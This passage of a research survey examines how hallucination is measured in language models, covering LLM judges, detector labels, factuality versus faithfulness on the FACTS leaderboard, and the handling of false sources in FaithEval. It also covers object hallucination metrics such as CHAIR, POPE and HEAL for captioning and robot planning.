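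Changing the judges also changes the level of the score. Averaged over its judges, version 1 would pass 86% of these responses and version 2 would pass 70%. This probably explains much of the difference between the two versions' top scores. Google DeepMind (2024) reported 83.6% for the best model at the launch of version 1, while the best model in the December 2025 results for version 2, which uses the same prompts, scored 74.2%. A reader comparing these two figures might conclude that models had become less faithful.

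Rankings can still be correct despite errors like these if the judges are equally harsh on every model. The validation doesn't show whether they are, because it doesn't break down the results by the model that wrote the response.

Vectara has also moved towards LLM judges. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* introduces FaithJudge, which gives an LLM judge examples of hallucinations that people have marked. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model documents to answer from.) The paper attributes the change to the limits of existing detectors and reports that the examples substantially improve automatic evaluation.

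### How labels can flatter a detector

Testing a hallucination detector requires answers already labelled right or wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how much these labels matter. Many earlier tests labelled an answer a hallucination if its ROUGE-L score was below 0.3. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and a reference answer. The paper replaces these labels with verdicts from GPT-4o mini and retests six detectors, using two small models and three sets of questions.

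The table gives average AUROC scores for three of the detectors. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question several times, and Eigenscore measures similar variation in the model's internal states.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE labels | Llama 3.1 8B, judge labels | Mistral 7B, ROUGE labels | Mistral 7B, judge labels |
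|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |

With the new labels, all six detectors did worse on Mistral's answers, but three did slightly better on Llama's. The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 45.9%, comes from perplexity on one set of questions, where the score fell from 0.852 to 0.584. That figure is the drop as a percentage of the lower score. As a percentage of the original score, the drop is 31%. But guessing scores 0.5, so the detector lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing, and 45.9% doesn't overstate the loss in this case.

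Much of the problem comes from answer length. A correct answer of more than 100 tokens consistently gets a ROUGE-L score below 0.3, because most of its words aren't in a reference answer of two or three words. The old ROUGE-based labels therefore mark it as a hallucination, and any detector that responds to length appears accurate. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds no information, raised the AUROC on one set of questions from 0.852 to 0.964.

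Answer length still helps detect wrong answers, which tended to be longer under the judge's labels as well. When the prompt included worked examples, the average length of Mistral's answers scored 0.713 as a detector, close to the 0.732 for semantic entropy, the best of the more complex methods.

To check both kinds of label, the team had three people mark each of 200 Mistral answers. People agreed with 40% of ROUGE's hallucination labels and 74% of the judge's. (One passage in the paper describes ROUGE as having high precision, but the abstract and results table show low precision.) The team deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so both would probably do better on ordinary answers.

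Newer automatic measures aren't necessarily better than ROUGE. ROUGE does badly in this paper, but across the full sets its scores separated the answers the judge marked right and wrong better than BERTScore, the entailment measure SummaC or two other alternatives did.

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 measures of a model's uncertainty on both kinds of error. For faithfulness they used RAGTruth, a set of answers in which people had marked unsupported passages. They took their other three tasks from *HalluLens*. One of their scores asks how much the remaining answers improve if a developer discards the most uncertain ones:

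prediction–rejection ratio = (detector − random) ÷ (ideal − random)

Each term is the quality of the answers kept, averaged over all rejection rates. If discarding answers at random gives 0.60, an ideal detector gives 0.90 and the real one gives 0.75, the ratio is 0.5.

Agnimo and colleagues found that the link between uncertainty and hallucination was often weak, and that the best measures changed from one setting to another. The rankings also changed between models on the same task, and the tasks differ in more than their axis. Responses in RAGTruth average about 194 tokens, whereas the reference answers for one of the *HalluLens* tasks average about six. The changes between settings therefore may not mean that the two axes need different detectors. The three models, from the Llama 2 and Mistral 7B families, are also small and old.

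The mix of questions can also distort a detector's score. Cherif found that hallucination rates differed by a factor of 37 across the three question sets in *HalluScan*. A detector that only identified which set a question came from could therefore get a good pooled score without finding any errors within a set. Three of the six detectors, including an LLM judge, tended to give correct answers higher hallucination scores than wrong ones.

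### Are the two axes separate quantities?

Factuality and faithfulness have separate definitions but may not be separate abilities. If the models that answered factual questions most accurately also kept closest to a source document, one test would be enough to rank models on both.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* tests the same 15 models on faithfulness (Grounding) and factuality (Parametric), which allows a comparison of the two. A third test, Search, has harder factual questions and gives every model the same web search tool. The scores are percentages from December 2025, with ranks in brackets. Developers have since released newer models.

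| Model | Grounding | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 (1) | 63.2 (2) | 63.9 (13) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 (2) | 30.7 (9) | 60.0 (15) |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 (3) | 55.8 (5) | 77.7 (2) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 (4) | 76.4 (1) | 83.8 (1) |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 (5) | 30.6 (10) | 73.2 (6) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet Thinking | 61.8 (6) | 29.0 (11) | 74.5 (5) |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 (7) | 16.0 (14) | 67.9 (7) |
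| Claude 4 Sonnet | 56.1 (8) | 20.4 (13) | 66.3 (9) |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 54.8 (9) | 33.2 (8) | 65.0 (11) |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 (10) | 58.6 (3) | 75.3 (3) |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 (11) | 43.2 (7) | 62.4 (14) |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 (12) | 51.5 (6) | 64.6 (12) |
| Grok 4 Fast | 43.1 (13) | 15.8 (15) | 67.3 (8) |
| o3 | 36.2 (14) | 57.1 (4) | 74.8 (4) |
| o4 mini | 29.3 (15) | 20.5 (12) | 66.2 (10) |

Model rankings on Grounding and Parametric barely agree, with a rank correlation of 0.28. o3 is fourth on Parametric, which tests recall of facts, but fourteenth on Grounding, which tests keeping to a document. GPT-5 mini is fourteenth on Parametric and seventh on Grounding. Using accuracy on attempted questions instead of overall accuracy raises the correlation only to 0.34, so differences in how often models decline to answer don't explain the weak agreement. Sampling error doesn't explain it either, as most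 of the scores have margins of error of about two points.

The two tests of *factuality* agree with each other no better, so this is weaker evidence for two separate abilities than it seems. The table gives the rank correlations for all 15 models and for the 13 that remain without Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Tests compared | All 15 models | Without the two Gemini 2.5 models |
|---|---|---|
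| Grounding and Parametric | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Grounding and Search | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| Parametric and Search | 0.23 | 0.47 |

It is reasonable to try leaving those two models out because the way the questions were chosen may have put them at a disadvantage. The team removed every Search question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, and also used Gemini models to filter out easy questions at other stages. The remaining questions may be ones on which the Gemini 2.5 models do unusually badly. Without these models, Search correlates moderately with both of the other tests, as one would expect, since it requires a model both to read documents and to get the facts right. Grounding and Parametric still hardly correlate. This pattern fits the idea of two abilities, but it is weak evidence because it depends so heavily on two models. With only 15 models, a correlation of 0.28 is compatible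 with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7.

Results on FACTS Multimodal, a set of questions about images, suggest the same thing. The questions require a model to describe the picture correctly and to supply facts that aren't in it, and the benchmark's rank correlation is 0.54 with each of Grounding and Parametric.

The way the tests are marked could also create disagreement. A single unsupported claim makes a whole response fail Grounding, so models that write long responses lose points that they wouldn't lose on a question with a one-word answer. The two judges for Grounding, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, took second and third place on it. The team used two judges because models tend to favour their own output. Favouritism towards models from the same developer can't fully explain the results, since o3 and o4 mini, which OpenAI makes along with GPT-5, came last.

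Rankings can also differ by subject. Claude 4.1 Opus and GPT-5 were only three points apart in accuracy on AA-Omniscience, but on FACTS Parametric Claude 4.1 Opus scored 33% and GPT-5 scored 56%. Both tests measure recall of facts from memory, so "factuality" may itself be several abilities.

Results from 2026 are more scattered. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, reported in March that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led both FACTS Parametric (78.93%) and FACTS Search (85.56%). In Vectara's summarisation leaderboard for May, as reproduced by the website CodingFleet, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a hallucination rate of 10.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 had 12.0%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that got few of the AA-Omniscience questions right, had 9.8%. A model apparently doesn't need to know much to summarise faithfully, but these gaps are small and the figures are second-hand. The leaderboard figures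 also come from a newer set of articles, so they can't be compared with the low rates for 2024 in *HalluLens*.

Better evidence would come from giving many models the same questions and sources, and having people score each claim separately against both the source and the world. Some of the sources would have to be wrong or incomplete, so that the two scores could differ. Evaluators would also need to compare answers of similar length and use at least two independently built tests each for factuality and faithfulness. If these are separate abilities, two tests of the same ability should agree with each other clearly more than with tests of the other, whichever models are left out.

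Training experiments could test whether factuality and faithfulness are separate abilities. A developer could train one model to keep to the documents it receives, then test its recall without documents, and train another on more facts, then test how well it keeps to documents. If each kind of training improved only the score it targeted, across several models, that would be stronger evidence for two abilities than any ranking. If both scores always rose together, evaluators would still need both labels to describe errors, but they could rank models with one test.

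## What is an error when the source and the world disagree?

When a source is wrong or incomplete, factuality and faithfulness can conflict. A model might add a true claim that the source doesn't support, or repeat a false claim from the source. The table shows how five of the positions described so far would classify these two claims.

| Position | True claim, unsupported by the source | False claim, supported by the source |
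|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues (two axes) | faithfulness error | factuality error |
| Liu and colleagues (trustworthiness) | hallucination | misinformation, probably |
| Bang and colleagues (*HalluLens*) | intrinsic hallucination | factual error, but not a hallucination |
| Kim and colleagues (confident errors) | depends on which answer the evaluator treats as correct | depends on the same choice |
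| Chakraborty and colleagues (decision-making) | hallucination if the developer requires agreement with the source | hallucination if the developer requires agreement with the facts |

None of the five surveys ranks contradicting the source as a better or worse error than contradicting the facts. An evaluator needs such a ranking whenever a model can avoid one error only by making the other.

### True additions in summaries

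Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept true additions, but they judged each summary as a whole. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) judged each name, date and number separately. In their main example, a BBC article reports a speech by "Mr Juncker", and the summary calls him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. The article contains neither his title nor his first name, but both are correct and help the reader.

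The team labelled 2,838 such items in 800 summaries of XSum articles that BART, a 2019 model, wrote. The article supported 67.7% of the items. Another 15.5% were true additions, 14.8% were additions that were false or that nobody could confirm online, and 1.9% misused something in the article. About half of the additions were true (441 of 862), whereas only about 6% of the summaries with additions in the 2020 study passed its truth test. BART was a better model than the earlier ones, but much of the gap probably comes from judging single items instead of whole summaries.

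Cao and colleagues also built a detector to separate true additions from false ones. It compares two probabilities for each item, one from a language model given only the rest of the summary and one from a model also given the article. If the item is false, the article should do little to make it more likely. The detector then finds the 20 labelled items with the most similar features and assigns their majority label.

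The detector correctly judged whether an item was true 91% of the time. But about 85% of the labelled items were true, so calling everything true would have scored nearly as well. When it had to classify items as supported, true additions or false additions, it identified only 56% of the false additions.

The researchers found signs that many true additions came from the articles BART had trained on. Such additions can become outdated. A model that learned Juncker's title from those articles would add it just as readily to an article written after he left office in 2019, when it would be wrong.

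### FaithEval

Cao and colleagues studied sources that left things out. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) also includes sources that are wrong. The benchmark has three kinds of context (the text supplied with a question), and every prompt includes an instruction to answer using only that text.

| Context | Problems | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | 2,400 | The text gives commuting figures for 2015, and the question is about 2009 | "unknown" |
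| Inconsistent | 1,500 | Two documents give different names for the tiger in *Life of Pi* | "conflict" |
| Counterfactual | 1,000 | The text describes wood as magnetic, and the question is why a branch floats | Wood is magnetic |

The prompts for unanswerable and inconsistent contexts tell the model when to reply "unknown" or "conflict". The counterfactual prompt offers no such option.

The team tested 18 models released by September 2024. On unanswerable contexts, every model scored at least 13.6 points lower than on the original texts, and Phi-3-medium fell from 75.8% to 7.4%. On inconsistent contexts, the GPT-4 models averaged about 89% and the Phi-3 models about 6%.

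GPT-4o scored 96.3% on the counterfactual task's questions without any text, but only 47.5% with the false text. The two scores use different answer keys. For example, the correct answer to why branches float changes from wood being buoyant to wood being magnetic when the text is added. The second score is therefore the rate at which GPT-4o repeated the false claim. Ming and colleagues treat the low rate as a failure of faithfulness, which is fair because the model was told to use only the text. But a user who wanted to know why branches float would prefer a model that never repeated the false claim.

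The marking also gives no credit for warning that the source is false. A response passes if it mentions the expected answer, so "wood is magnetic" and "the text describes wood as magnetic, which is false" would both pass.

Some developers use only part of the benchmark. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continued training of frontier models, uses the unanswerable and inconsistent contexts because they match legal work, where case files are often incomplete or contradictory. It leaves out the counterfactual contexts, which avoids rewarding a model for repeating falsehoods, but the remaining tests don't show what the model does when a document is complete, consistent and wrong.

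### How newer models handle false documents

In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro with sources that contradict the facts. They started with 150 exam questions in psychology, economics and health, and kept the 86 suitable ones that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without help. A language model then wrote documents arguing for a wrong answer to each question.

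The models chose the wrong answer more than half the time when the prompt included the false document. Across these questions and those from two older benchmarks, only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict. GPT-5.4 mentioned it most often, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were the most likely to keep to the right answer.

FaithEval's counterfactual questions were the exception, because the models mostly resisted the false context. Luo and colleagues count this as a good result, but it would be a failure under FaithEval's own answer key.

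Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned conflicts substantially more often in their reasoning than in the explanations they gave with their answers. Chat products often hide the reasoning, so many users would never see the warning.

The team also set realistic tasks, some with low stakes (such as updating personal notes) and some with high stakes (such as drafting an official leaflet). Claude Sonnet 5 tended to refuse the high-stakes tasks, while GPT-5.4 tended to do them and correct the false claim. The other three models complied about equally often whatever the stakes.

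Models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, so they warned least often about the errors that readers are also most likely to miss. The plausibility ratings came from the models rather than from experts, and the researchers used no system prompt, whereas a real product might have one that asks for warnings.

The supplied text can also contradict itself. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, found that seven models consistently favoured whichever evidence came earlier. If two clauses of a contract disagree, a model may report one of them only because it comes first.

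A model that departs from the prompt isn't always correcting it either. Hu and colleagues describe someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, presumably because people usually walk short distances, but the car has to get there too. On 500 everyday choices of this kind, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. A model could likewise misread an unusual contract clause as the usual one.

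### A contract and a leaflet

Suppose a homeowner asks a model to summarise a British building contract before he signs it. The builder copied the contract from an old template, so it charges VAT (a sales tax) at 17.5%, although the standard rate has been 20% since 2011. On a £10,000 job the difference is £250. The homeowner needs to see the 17.5%, because that is the rate in the contract. A summary that silently changes it to 20% hides a mistake that he could have asked the builder to fix.

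Suppose a parent has a leaflet from the 1990s that allows aspirin from the age of 12, and she asks a model whether her 14-year-old can take it for flu. British advice is now that nobody under 16 should take aspirin unless a doctor prescribes it, because it is linked to Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that can be fatal. Answering "yes" would be faithful to the leaflet but dangerous. She needs the answer "no", which the leaflet doesn't support.

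A benchmark might combine the two standards into one score, where *F* is faithfulness, *T* is factuality and *w* is the weight on faithfulness:

score = *wF* + (1 − *w*)*T*

If each reply counts as a single claim, a reply that repeats the source's error has *F* = 1 and *T* = 0, so it scores *w*. A reply that silently corrects the error has *F* = 0 and *T* = 1, so it scores 1 − *w*. If *w* is above one half, repeating the error scores higher for both documents, which is wrong for the leaflet. If *w* is below one half, silent correction scores higher for both, which is wrong for the contract. If *w* is exactly one half, the two replies tie.

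Requiring every claim to be both faithful to the source and factually correct doesn't help. Repeating the source's error and silently correcting it would both score zero, while "the contract includes VAT" would get full marks because it omits the rate.

A better summary would be "The contract charges VAT at 17.5%, but the standard rate is now 20%." The words "the contract charges" turn a false claim about tax into a true claim about the contract. Both of the summary's claims are true, and the contract supports one of them, so *T* = 1 and *F* = 1/2. The combined score is 1 − *w*/2, which is higher than the score for silent correction whenever faithfulness has any weight, and higher than the score for repetition when *w* is below two thirds.

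A combined score can reward a summary for warning about its source only if the evaluator scores each claim separately and keeps the attribution when splitting the sentence. A benchmark that fails a whole response for one unsupported claim would give the summary zero for faithfulness.

Strict definitions of faithfulness have the same effect. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that checks each step of a model's reasoning, counts a step as unfaithful if it introduces any claim that the supplied text doesn't support. Taken literally, this rule makes the warning about the 20% rate unfaithful. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) calls for a model to decline when the text lacks the answer, and treats a correct answer then as a possible sign that the model relied on its own knowledge. Both rules make sense for testing whether a model used a text, but they would discourage it from warning the parent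 about aspirin.

### Three proposed answers

Bang and colleagues write that when a source contradicts well-known facts, developers must decide whether following instructions or being factual matters more for their application. If factuality matters more, a developer could want the answer "Paris" even though the paper's example document places the Olympics on Mars.

This works when a developer knows the application in advance, as the maker of a contract summariser does. A general chatbot often has to infer how the answer will be used. A worried parent or a historian of medicine could ask "What does this leaflet allow?", and a parent who doesn't know that the leaflet is out of date can't tell the model.

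Choosing factuality also doesn't mean trusting the model's memory, which may be older than the document. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), the text of a keynote talk, reports experiments on facts that change over time or are open to dispute. The more changeable a fact was, the less a supplied text tended to shift the model's answer, even though a recent document is most useful for such facts. A parent who gives an older model a new leaflet could therefore still get the old advice.

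**Follow the source but flag the conflict.** This works for the contract. For the leaflet, the model should start with "no" and then explain that the leaflet is out of date, because "yes, though the advice may have changed" is still a poor answer to the parent. In both cases the user should learn what the document contains and what is true, but which comes first depends on the task. This seems the best of the three answers, provided that the model's warnings are reliable.

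However, asking a model to warn about conflicts can make it less accurate on texts that have none. When Ming and colleagues added the "conflict" instruction to questions about consistent texts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%.

Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, found a similar trade-off in agents that search for information over many steps. (This Sun is not the first author of *TrustLLM*.) They told the agents to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts. On MoNaCo, a set of research questions, the share of GPT-5's wrong answers that expressed uncertainty rose from 1.6% to 60.7%, but its accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%. They didn't test whether the drop in accuracy was statistically significant.

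A benchmark can report separate scores for factuality and faithfulness, so that the buyer of a contract summariser can check faithfulness and the buyer of a health chatbot can check factuality. But these scores can miss whether a model warns users that the source may be wrong. Suppose two models each repeat the source's error in half of the cases and correct it in the other half, but one always includes a warning and the other never does. If the benchmark marks only the final answer, both models get 50% on each score.

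### What a benchmark would need to reward flagging

The answer format has to allow a warning, which a single letter or an "exact answer" does not. A warning should get credit only if it appears in the text the user sees.

The benchmark also needs matching documents without errors, since otherwise a model could get full marks by flagging everything. A simple score would be the percentage of faulty documents the model flags minus the percentage of sound ones it flags. A model that flags every document would score 0, and one that flags 60% of the faulty documents and 5% of the sound ones would score 55.

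Sun and colleagues use such controls when they measure whether an agent notices a conflict while working, but not when they measure whether it tells the user. The second measure covers only wrong answers on tasks with a conflict, so an agent that ended every answer with "I may be mistaken" would score 100%. A benchmark should require the warning to identify the specific problem, such as the VAT rate.

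Each test should specify what the user wants the answer for, and the set should include uses that require opposite treatment of a false claim. Luo and colleagues record whether a model corrects a false claim instead of restating it. That is right for the parent, but a contract summary should restate the 17.5% and add the correction. Their scheme nearly covers this, because it separately records whether the model mentions the conflict and makes clear which claims come from the document.

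A test should include some documents that are correct where the model's memory is out of date. Luo and colleagues kept only questions that the models could already answer, which makes the results easy to interpret but means that the document is always wrong when it disagrees with the model's memory. A model that always favoured its memory over the document would do well on such a test but badly with a leaflet newer than its training data.

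Finally, people need to check the marking, because this kind of benchmark deliberately creates conflicts between reference and memory, which can lead LLM judges to make mistakes. A judge might, for example, mark the 17.5% as wrong. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines this problem. People don't always agree either. When Sun and colleagues' three annotators judged whether the agent had admitted uncertainty, they agreed with one another on 85.3% of final answers.

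## Do measures made for text carry over to robots and agents?

Measures made for text only partly carry over to robots. Counting supported claims can show that a planner has named an object that isn't in the room, but not whether the robot finished the job or hurt anyone while doing it. Evaluators of robots and other agents therefore also check objects, states, actions, safety limits and outcomes. Image captions are an intermediate case, because a caption is text but is checked against a scene.

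### Objects that aren't in the picture

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR, a measure of how often captions mention objects that the picture doesn't contain. It has two versions:

- CHAIRᵢ = absent objects mentioned ÷ all objects mentioned
- CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one absent object ÷ all captions

In their example, the picture shows a woman using a mobile phone, and one model's caption says she is sitting on a bench. There is no bench, so one of the three objects the caption mentions is absent and CHAIRᵢ is 0.33. Another model's caption correctly leaves out the bench, but it scores only 0.54 on CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity to human captions, while the caption with the bench scores 0.87.

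Rohrbach and colleagues limited the test to 80 kinds of object and mapped synonyms onto them, so that "player" counts as a person. They built the reference for each picture by combining the objects in its labels with those in captions that people had written. Using either source alone made the hallucination rates too high, because people don't mention everything they see, and the labels cover dining tables but not coffee tables.

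Between 7.4% and 17.7% of the captions in the main test named an absent object. Training a model called TopDown to score higher on CIDEr raised its share of such captions from 8.4% to 13.6%. The models are long obsolete, but this result still matters for anyone who trains a model on a score.

Researchers still use CHAIR. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, applies it to detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens. A longer description has more chances to name an absent object, so CHAIRₛ tends to rise with length even if CHAIRᵢ stays the same.

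Ji and colleagues extend their two kinds of hallucination to captions. An intrinsic object hallucination is an object that is wrong or definitely absent, and an extrinsic one is an object that nobody can confirm from the image. CHAIR treats both kinds alike because it checks only whether an object is on its list of objects in the image. If a caption mentions a bench on an empty lawn or a carton of milk inside a closed fridge, CHAIR counts either as a hallucination, although the milk may well exist.

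*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) criticises the caption-based method as sensitive to prompt wording and biased towards short captions. In its alternative, POPE, the model answers yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" and is scored on accuracy, precision, recall and F1. The correct answer is "yes" for half of the questions, according to *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), so a model that always answers "yes" gets 50% accuracy.

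*Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) explains how POPE chooses the absent objects. One set uses random objects, one uses common objects, and one uses objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. For a photo of a desk with a keyboard, the last set might include a question about a mouse. The paper also adds a test with one present and three absent objects per picture, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 75% of the time.

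POPE's accuracy score combines two errors, reporting an object that isn't there and missing one that is. Missing an object is a minor error in a caption, which doesn't have to mention everything, but it matters much more for a robot, which may hit a person it missed. Precision and recall separate the two errors, so they are more useful than accuracy for robots. CHAIR doesn't count missed objects.

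### Tasks that don't fit the scene

*HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) adapted both measures to test language models that plan for household robots. (This is a different Chakraborty from the one who defined hallucination for decision-making.) The model receives a task in ordinary language and a list of the objects in the scene, with each object's current and possible states. It returns a set of goals, such as "the washing machine is on" or "the soap is inside the washing machine", which other software would turn into movements.

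The paper defines hallucination as content that the observed environment doesn't support. An output is a hallucination if it names any object outside *O*, the set of objects in the scene, or any state outside *S*, the set of allowed states. The formula defines *S* as every state that any object can have, so a plan to switch on a chair wouldn't count as a hallucination if something else in the scene can be switched on. The paper's examples use each object's own list of states, which makes more sense.

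The team started with tasks from two simulated environments, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, and created mismatches in four ways. GPT-4o wrote the new wording for the first and third changes in the table.

| Change | Example | Right response | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an absent object to the task | A laundry task mentions a refrigerator | Ignore the refrigerator | 438 |
| Remove a needed object from the scene | The scene no longer has a washing machine | No plan | 1,260 |
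| Rename objects in the scene | The scene lists a "washer", and the task says "washing machine" | Plan with the scene's names | 438 |
| Replace the whole scene | A laundry task in a scene with only a table and a plate | No plan | 438 |

They tested 12 models, all from mid-2025 or earlier. The next table gives CHAIRᵢ for six of them in VirtualHome, as a percentage of the objects mentioned.

| Model | Unchanged | Absent object added | Needed object removed | Objects renamed | Scene replaced |
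|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.7 | 25.6 | 20.4 | 17.0 | 38.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.5 | 12.8 | 22.8 | 8.0 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 36.0 |

Nearly every model did worst when the scene was replaced. The stronger models mostly ignored an irrelevant refrigerator, but when the scene contained nothing they needed, they often planned as if it did. Gemini 2.5 Flash did far worse than the older Gemini 2.0 Flash and about as badly as the small Llama model.

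Reasoning before answering may be part of the explanation. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate in the replaced scenes fell from 36.0% to 18.4% when its reasoning was switched off. Two small DeepSeek models show how reasoning could have this effect. Both wrote in their reasoning that the washing machine wasn't on the list, that the task implied one, and that they might include it.

The HEAL version of POPE checks whether the plan mentions each absent object, rather than asking the model about it. The score is the share of these checks that come out "yes". CHAIRᵢ and POPE can give very different results. In the replaced scenes, Llama 3.3 70B's CHAIRᵢ was higher in BEHAVIOR (45.0%) than in VirtualHome (37.6%), but its POPE score was much lower (12.8% against 60.1%). CHAIRᵢ divides by the number of objects the plans mention, while POPE divides by the number of absent objects the evaluator checks for. A model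 that rarely makes a plan, but fills the few it makes with absent objects, would therefore do badly on CHAIRᵢ and well on POPE.

Feedback helped less than one might expect when the team gave three small models their own answers back with a list of objects that the scene didn't contain. Gemma 2 9B's rate in the replaced scenes fell only from 52.6% to 38.2%. This feedback would be harder to give a robot in a real home, because somebody would first have to work out which objects were missing.

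Most of these tests don't measure perception, because the simulator supplies a scene list that is always correct. In a small extra test, three vision models received the scene as an image, as text or as both. All three mentioned absent objects least often when they received both. Gemma 3 12B's POPE score was 36.7% with the image, 33.0% with the text and 24.1% with both.

### A plan can fit the scene and still be wrong

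Suppose a user tells a robot to turn on the washing machine in a room that has a shower but no washing machine. The robot could respond in three ways.

| Response | Does what the instruction asks? | Uses only objects in the scene? | Hallucination in HEAL? | Right response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the washing machine | yes | no | yes | no |
| Turn on the shower | no | yes | no | no |
| Make no plan | no | yes | no | yes |

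The first plan is faithful to the instruction but contradicts the scene. The instruction and the scene are both part of the input, so anyone using a single faithfulness score would have to decide which one counts. The second plan comes from the study itself, where a model turned on the shower instead of the missing machine. The plan names no absent object, so it gets a perfect CHAIR score.

Such plans were common. HEAL counted how many of five models' hallucination-free outputs in VirtualHome correctly contained no plan. In the replaced scenes, the share ranged from 17% for Mistral Large to 74% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 66%. In scenes where only some of the needed objects had been removed, no model did better than about 20%. Part of a plan may still be worth carrying out in some of those cases, though not when the task is to turn on a shower.

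Even on unchanged tasks, hallucination-free plans, which used only the objects present, often had goals that differed from what the user wanted. Compared with the reference goals, the same five models had F1 scores between 0.26 and 0.43.

In another case, the task was to pick up a cat and stroke it. The model wrote that there was no cat and that the goal was impossible, but then set itself the goal of picking up some clothes. In a summary, pointing out the conflict would have been most of what was needed. A robot also has to stop, and a text measure that gave credit for the warning would not detect the failure to stop.

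The measure can also be too strict. One task was to put books on a shelf without bumping into the printer, but the room had no printer. The model added the goal "not touching the printer". The measure counts this as a hallucination, even though the goal is harmless when there is no printer to touch.

The renamed objects raise a different problem. If the scene lists a "pail" and the plan says "bucket", an evaluator of text would accept the plan, but HEAL counts it as a hallucination. That is reasonable if the robot's software looks objects up by their exact names, because the plan would then fail. But adding a short list of synonyms to the software would fix that failure, while a plan that needs a missing washing machine would still fail. This difference matters when reading the results because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's highest rate in the table (31.0%) is for renamed objects.

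HEAL also treats the scene list as complete. A robot asked to fetch milk should usually look in the fridge, even if it can't see any milk yet. The definition, taken literally, would make "take the milk from the fridge" a hallucination. This is the extrinsic case that Ji and colleagues describe. A sensible measure for real homes would allow the robot to search before giving up.

### Seeing, reasoning and acting

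Scoring each part of a decision separately can show where it went wrong. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Towards End-to-End Embodied Decision Making via Multi-Modal Large Language Model* with a benchmark called PCA-EVAL. Its 300 multiple-choice questions cover driving, household robots and the game Minecraft. Each question shows a picture and asks what to do next.

The model describes the picture, gives its reasoning and chooses an action. It gets a perception point if the description includes the key fact, such as a clear road. It gets a cognition point if it reasons correctly, for instance that a clear road means the car can keep driving. It gets an action point for choosing the right action.

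The table compares GPT-4V, which received the images as input, with two language models that had no access to them and used a system called HOLMES to get information from object detectors and other tools. The results are dated, but they show how the scores relate to each other.

| System | Perception | Cognition | Action | Perception, household only | Action, household only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
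| GPT-4V | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 with HOLMES | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| ChatGPT with HOLMES | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The overall gaps between GPT-4V and GPT-4 come to only about ten questions and could be due to chance. The household results are clearer, with ChatGPT with HOLMES identifying the key fact more often than GPT-4V but choosing the right action much less often. A measure that checked only the descriptions would have ranked these two systems in the wrong order.

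Cognition scores correlate more closely with action scores than perception scores do. Part of the reason may be that evaluators judge the reasoning by whether it leads to the right action. In one example, ChatGPT correctly concluded that the pedestrian crossing in a picture was empty and recommended keeping the same speed. The expected answer was to slow down at any crossing. ChatGPT's factual claims were all true, and the disagreement was about how careful a driver should be.

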